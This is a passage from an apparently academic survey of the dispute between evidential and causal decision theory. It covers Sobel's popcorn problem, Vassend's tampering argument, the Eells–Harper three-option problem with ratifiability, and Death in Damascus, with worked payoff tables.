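If her acts and the popcorn became independent at the last row, she would think popcorn very probable whether she went or stayed. Both formulas would then favor going. According to Sobel, further rounds of calculation "could only confirm the results of earlier calculations". Yet she has learned nothing about the vendor's stock since she sat down, and an agent who used the causal rule from the start would have stayed.

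Sobel thought philosophers had missed such cases because Newcomb's problem happens to have an act that is best in every state. He doubted that anyone would have tried a tickle defence if they had noticed earlier that this feature was incidental.

Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), where he defended both the evidential theory and his account of deliberation, and argued that Sobel's case is "not a genuine counterexample". Sobel did not withdraw the case. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), he again argued that ideal evidential and causal agents would act differently in some problems where no act is best in every state. He added that they would hope for different things in some problems about other people's acts, or about events that are not acts at all. This matters if a theory of rational choice should fit with a theory of what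 it is rational to want to be true. Watching one's own deliberation seems unlikely to help in these last problems, because the event does not result from that deliberation.

The most doubtful step in Sobel's argument is the rise in the probability of popcorn. If the woman would do the same calculation whether or not the signal was on the screen, its result is no evidence about the signal, and she should keep her probability of popcorn at 0.05. If she would go because of the calculation, her going is no evidence of popcorn either. The evidential value of going is then −9, the same as its causal value, and she should stay.

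But under the evidential rule, she cannot settle on staying. If she firmly decided to stay but went anyway, the most likely explanation would be that the signal had made her go. Going would therefore again be strong evidence of popcorn, and its evidential value would return to about 9. Sobel himself described this possibility, as going intentionally without having decided to go. He found it far more natural than correlated slips between prisoners, and he also used it against the ratifiability test.

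Symmetric fallibility fails here because she is much more likely to slip into going when there is popcorn than when there is none. Eells and Sober's assumption that slips are random would rule out this correlation and allow her to stay. On this reading, the popcorn problem is therefore only as strong as Armendt's case against that assumption.

Sobel also mentions a version in which the manager reliably predicts demand and stocks popcorn to match. Such a manager would foresee the woman's calculation, so her going would remain evidence of popcorn even if the calculation was her only reason for going. But this version is less damaging to the evidential theory. If she knows that she follows the evidential rule, and that the manager probably knows it too, she has good reason to expect popcorn, so it is no longer obvious that she should stay in her seat.

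### Vassend's argument from doing nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, attacks the evidential theory without using a Newcomb-type problem. A person owns a computer that sometimes freezes. She doesn't know how to repair it, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone, since that won't change how well it works and tampering will probably make it worse. Vassend thinks she can see this without working out exact probabilities.

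Let S be the state in which the computer works all week. The natural way to put her two reasons in evidential terms is

P(S | leave it) = P(S),

P(S | tamper with it) < P(S).

These cannot both be true if she might tamper with it, because P(S) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to tamper or not. In Vassend's example, the computer has failed about once every three weeks, so the probability that it works all week is about 2/3 if she leaves it alone. To add some figures, suppose that tampering would lower this to 1/3 and that she has a 10 percent chance of tampering. Then P(S) is about 0.63, which is less than 2/3, so leaving the computer alone appears to raise its chance of working. Metatickles do not help, because her act and the computer's behaviour have no common cause to screen off.

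Vassend requires only that people's other beliefs be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to their own acts. People need not actually have such probabilities. But his proof does need the assignment to give tampering a probability above zero. If it gives leaving the computer alone a probability of 1, both statements can be true.

The causal theory that Vassend prefers doesn't have this difficulty. It uses the original probabilities if the computer is left alone and a worse set if someone intervenes.

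An evidential theorist can give up the equation and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. The evidential rule then still gives the right advice. Vassend objects that the owner could no longer set P(S) to match the computer's past record. But if that record comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, it is evidence about P(S | leave it), which she can still set at 2/3.

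His other reply is more serious. If evidential theorists may use any causal knowledge they like to set their conditional probabilities, they can copy the causal theory's advice in every problem, and little of the dispute remains. This reply challenges their account of why an act is right, but it does not describe a problem in which a self-aware agent who follows the evidential rule acts wrongly, since with these probabilities she leaves the computer alone.

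## A three-option problem for causal decision theory

Eells defended the evidential rule in half of his symposium paper. In the other half, he described a decision in which causal decision theory recommends an act that the agent would reject once she learned she had chosen it. Harper (1985), in *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory*, agreed with him about the right choice but disagreed about how to fix the theory.

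### The problem and its thresholds

In 1987 Eells and Harper presented a similar but simpler problem, which Armendt reports. An agent can choose A, B or C. A predictor whom she considers very reliable has already forecast whether she will choose C. He has not forecast whether she prefers A or B, and she cannot influence what he has done.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
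| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If q is her probability that he forecast C, the causal values are

U(A) = 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q,

U(B) = 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q,

U(C) = 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q.

B is worth more than C when q is below 1/3, and C is worth more than A when q is below 1/2. Under the causal theory, the agent should therefore choose B when q is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when it is above 1/2. C is the best choice in the middle range because it does fairly well in both columns, even though it is not the best act in either.

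| q | A | B | C | Causal recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | B |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | C |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | A |

### Ratifiability

Her choice is evidence about the forecast. If she starts at q = 0.4 and chooses C, she learns that the predictor very probably forecast C, and given that information, A would have been better.

A ratifiable act does not have this defect. Skyrms defines the idea precisely. Let U(X | A) be the causal value of act X, worked out with the probabilities that the states have given that the agent does A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if

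U(A | A) ≥ U(X | A) for every available act X.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever act she chooses. Each row of the table gives the value of every act, assuming she has chosen the act named on the left.

| Supposed choice | q | A | B | C | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.04 | 2.99 | 2.02 | B |
| B | 0.01 | 1.04 | 2.99 | 2.02 | B |
| C | 0.99 | 4.96 | 2.01 | 3.98 | A |

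Only B is still best when she supposes that she has chosen it, so only B is ratifiable. The same table gives the evidential values, because an act's evidential value is its causal value on the supposition that she does it. These are 1.04 for A, 2.99 for B and 3.98 for C. An agent who follows the evidential rule without metatickles therefore picks C, which Eells and Harper both considered a mistake.

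The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a starker example of the same pattern. An agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a white box contains a million dollars, so under the causal theory she should open it instead of a black box whose possible contents are worth far less. But choosing the white box would give her near-conclusive evidence that the predictor has put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black one. According to Schwarz, adding a ratifiability requirement to the causal theory was a popular response to such cases in the early 1980s.

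Jeffrey had introduced ratifiability for a different purpose, to help the evidential theory reach the right answer in Newcomb-type problems. His test supposes that the agent has made a decision and then compares the acts by their evidential values. Harper compared them by their causal values instead. The tests give different results in the popcorn problem, which Sobel used against Jeffrey's test. Even if the woman has decided to stay, going would be evidence of popcorn, so staying fails Jeffrey's test. Staying passes Harper's test because a decision to stay makes popcorn improbable, which gives going the lower causal value. Going also passes, because a decision to go makes popcorn probable, but staying has the higher causal value before she decides.

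### What deliberation does to the choice

An agent who watches her deliberation might reach B without a separate test. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts at q = 0.4 and treats each leaning as evidence about the forecast. A leaning towards C raises q to 0.8, and a leaning towards A or B lowers it to 0.2.

When q is 0.4, she leans towards C, which raises q to 0.8. A is now best, at 4.2 against 3.6 for C, so she leans towards A. That lowers q to 0.2, and B becomes best. Leaning towards B gives her no reason to raise q again, so she settles on B.

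This path depends on how sharply each leaning changes her probabilities. Armendt saw no reason to think that every plausible way of learning from deliberation would lead to B, and a small change to the illustration supports him. Suppose that the agent changes her mind gradually, increasing her probability of choosing any act that is worth more than her current average, and that she always sets q equal to her probability of choosing C. She starts with a 40 percent chance of choosing C and a 30 percent chance of choosing each of the others. She becomes more inclined towards C, and as q rises, A overtakes B. At q = 0.5, A and C are each worth 3 and B is worth only 2.5. Her probability of choosing B falls to zero, and she ends evenly divided between A and C, because leaning further towards either one would make the other look better. She has attended to her deliberation throughout, yet she has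 moved away from B, the only ratifiable act.

### Harper's rule and its costs

According to Armendt, Eells considered adding a ratifiability test to the causal theory but rejected the idea and concluded that the theory needs metatickles. Harper thought the test was workable and preferable to a commitment to metatickles.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, states Harper's proposal as a two-step rule. The agent first discards every option that is not ratifiable. She then chooses the remaining option with the highest causal value at the last moment of deliberation. If her only options are A, B and C, she must choose B whatever her value of q, because only B is ratifiable.

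The title of the 1987 talk mentions the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In one common form of the principle, an agent who would choose C when only B and C are available should not switch to B merely because a third option becomes available. Harper's rule violates this principle here. Without A, both B and C are ratifiable, and at q = 0.4 the agent chooses C. When A is available, C is no longer ratifiable and she chooses B, although she would never choose A. The unsupplemented causal theory recommends C in both cases.

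Some decisions have no ratifiable option. Harper handled these by allowing mixed acts, in which the agent lets a chance device choose for her. But mixed acts also change the answer to the three-option problem. Suppose she can toss a fair coin between A and C, and the predictor foresees the toss but not how the coin will land. If he then forecasts C half the time, q is 0.5 on the supposition that she tosses. With q at 0.5, A, C and the toss are all worth 3 and B is worth 2.5, so the toss is ratifiable. If q is 0.4 at the last moment, the toss is worth 2.7 and B is worth 2.6. Under Harper's rule, as Weirich states it, she should then toss.

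Skyrms warns against taking such devices for granted, because randomising may carry a penalty or the predictor may foresee the result. Even a small penalty would make the coin toss unratifiable, because at even odds she would do better to take A. The case for B as the only acceptable choice therefore depends partly on which options the agent has.

Weirich also objected to the second step. In the Nice Demon, the problem behind Skyrms's proof about continuous deliberation, both acts are ratifiable, but a correct forecast is worth 1 for one act and 2 for the other. If the agent happens to think at the last moment that the demon probably forecast the less valuable act, Harper's rule requires her to choose that act. Weirich thought this was wrong for an ideal agent whose thinking takes no time, because her probabilities just before she decides don't reflect the information that the decision itself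 provides.

Weirich proposed a rule that rejects an option only if, supposing the agent chooses it, some alternative would do better and no series of further improvements leads back to it. The agent then takes the remaining option with the best expected result, counting her choice as evidence. In the three-option problem, this rule eliminates A because B improves on A and nothing improves on B. C survives because, although A improves on C when the predictor has forecast C, C improves on A when he has not. B and C remain, with expected results of 2.99 and 3.98, so the rule selects C. Weirich wanted a theory that took account of both causal influence and ratifiability, but his rule gives a different answer from Eells and Harper's in their own example.

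### Armendt's defence of unratifiable choices

Armendt denied that the causal theory gave the wrong answer. He thought it plain that an agent who enters the problem with a probability that favours A or C should choose A or C. He described his dispute with Eells and Harper as largely "a clash of intuitions about correct answers". He also considered why someone might reject the original recommendation.

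One reason is that the agent may learn something by watching herself deliberate. Armendt agreed that she should use any such information, but she can do so within the causal theory by recalculating the values. Whether she has the information is separate from how she should evaluate her options once she has it. An agent who learns from her deliberation and one who doesn't may choose differently, and both may be correct given what they know.

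The other reason, which Armendt believed Eells and Harper had in mind, is that correct choices are ratifiable whenever a ratifiable choice exists. Armendt rejected this. An agent would remain happy with a ratifiable choice after making it, but he thought that a correct choice is one with the highest causal value. He pointed to Skyrms's Shell Game, where a ratifiable choice exists but does not have the highest causal value. Weirich agrees that the rational choice in that problem is not ratifiable.

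Armendt's separation of information from evaluation is persuasive. If the agent decides on C and can still change her mind, her decision is new evidence that the predictor forecast C. Under the causal theory, she should then switch to A and, if she notices that she has switched, choose B. She needs no further principle to correct herself. If she has no chance to reconsider, it is hard to see why she should have evaluated her options as though q were something other than 0.4, the value she had at the time.

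Someone who thinks C is wrong at q = 0.4 also has to explain why. If the predictor is right, people who choose C receive 4 and people who choose B receive 3. The complaint against C is that A would have paid 5 with the same forecast. This is a causal complaint, like the two-boxer's complaint that a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

### Equal need or superfluity

Skyrms's result about self-knowledge does give Eells's comparative claim some support. It implies that an agent who fully anticipates her own causal reasoning is already certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In the three-option problem without mixed acts, she must be certain that she will choose B, so she cannot start with q at 0.4 if she trusts the predictor. The causal theory therefore recommends A or C only to agents who know less about themselves. Eells had made a very similar point about the evidential theory and Newcomb's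 problem.

But if both theories need self-knowledge, that puts them on a par at most. This shared need would make the causal theory superfluous only if the evidential theory, given the same self-knowledge, always did at least as well and had some further advantage. In his 1982 book, Eells argued that a successful evidential approach would have important advantages. One of them, which Khan mentions, is that the evidential theory gives the same values however one divides the possibilities into states, whereas many versions of the causal theory work only if one divides them suitably.

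A defender of the evidential theory who relies on ratifiability loses some of this advantage. Skyrms points out that defining ratifiability in Jeffrey's system requires first separating the agent's acts from states that she cannot influence. Anyone who has made that separation can find the best act more simply by calculating causal value. Eells avoids this objection by using metatickles instead of a ratifiability test, but he has to show that self-observation leads to the right act.

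The two rules also differ slightly in how much self-knowledge they require. Even by Eells and Harper's standard, an agent who ignores her own deliberation chooses correctly under the causal rule whenever q is below 1/3, but an agent who follows the evidential rule without metatickles chooses C for any value of q, provided she trusts the predictor.

### Death in Damascus

Khan examines a problem that, unlike the three-option problem, has no act the agent can settle on. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, who reliably predicts where she will be, has already chosen which city to go to. In Khan's version, survival adds 10 to the value of an outcome and fleeing subtracts 1.

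| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Whether she leans towards staying in Damascus or fleeing to Aleppo, Death is probably in the city she leans towards, so she should choose the other. Neither act is therefore ratifiable. The evidential rule favours staying, because she expects to meet Death either way and staying spares her the journey. If he is 99 percent reliable, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9.

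The acts tie on the causal formula when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, hold that she should deliberate until she reaches a tie. With 99 percent reliability after either act, she reaches it when her probability of fleeing is about 0.449. Khan, using Joyce's method, gives 0.474, but the argument does not depend on the difference. If she has a suitable chance device, her only ratifiable option is to flee with the probability that produces the tie.

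Khan asks whether an evidential agent would reach the same point in Huttegger's model, where deliberation gradually removes the correlation between act and state. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he is there given that she flees. The evidential values are

V(stay) = 10x,

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y,

which are equal when x + y = 0.9. She prefers to stay when the sum is higher and to flee when it is lower.

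As the agent deliberates, x and y move towards each other. Khan thinks it plausible that they meet at their average, because both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more weight. If so, their sum never changes and stays on the same side of 0.9. If she starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, the sum is 1 and she becomes certain that she will stay. If she instead thinks Death is only 80 percent reliable about people who flee, y is 0.80 and the sum is 0.81, so she becomes certain that she will flee.

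This explains why Huttegger's model works better in Newcomb's problem, where the choice depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which deliberation reduces to zero. In Death in Damascus the choice depends on their sum, and removing the correlation does not determine the sum. The traveller would stay if x rose to 0.99 and y did not change, but she would flee if y fell to 0.01 instead.

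If x and y meet at their average, she finishes at the causal theorist's mixed act only if x and y sum to exactly 0.9 at the start and she already has the required probability of fleeing. Deliberation would then contribute nothing to her choice. If x and y can meet elsewhere, the correlation must disappear exactly when she reaches both the tie and the right probability. Khan says this reconciliation "appears forced" and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the theories.

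Agreement on the mixed act is a demanding test. Khan notes that Joyce's causal theory permits every act at the tie, so it does not forbid the evidential agent to stay. Her final beliefs are harder to defend. In the example with a sum of 1, she ends up certain that she will stay but gives Death only an even chance of being in Damascus, although she began by thinking him 99 percent reliable. If she still thought him that reliable, she would expect him in Damascus. With her act no longer evidence about his location, fleeing would then be worth 8.9 and staying 0.1, so she would start to lean towards fleeing. An evidential agent whose expectations about Death followed her own leanings in this way would face the same instability as a causal one. Their theories would then agree, but she still could not settle on an act without a chance device.
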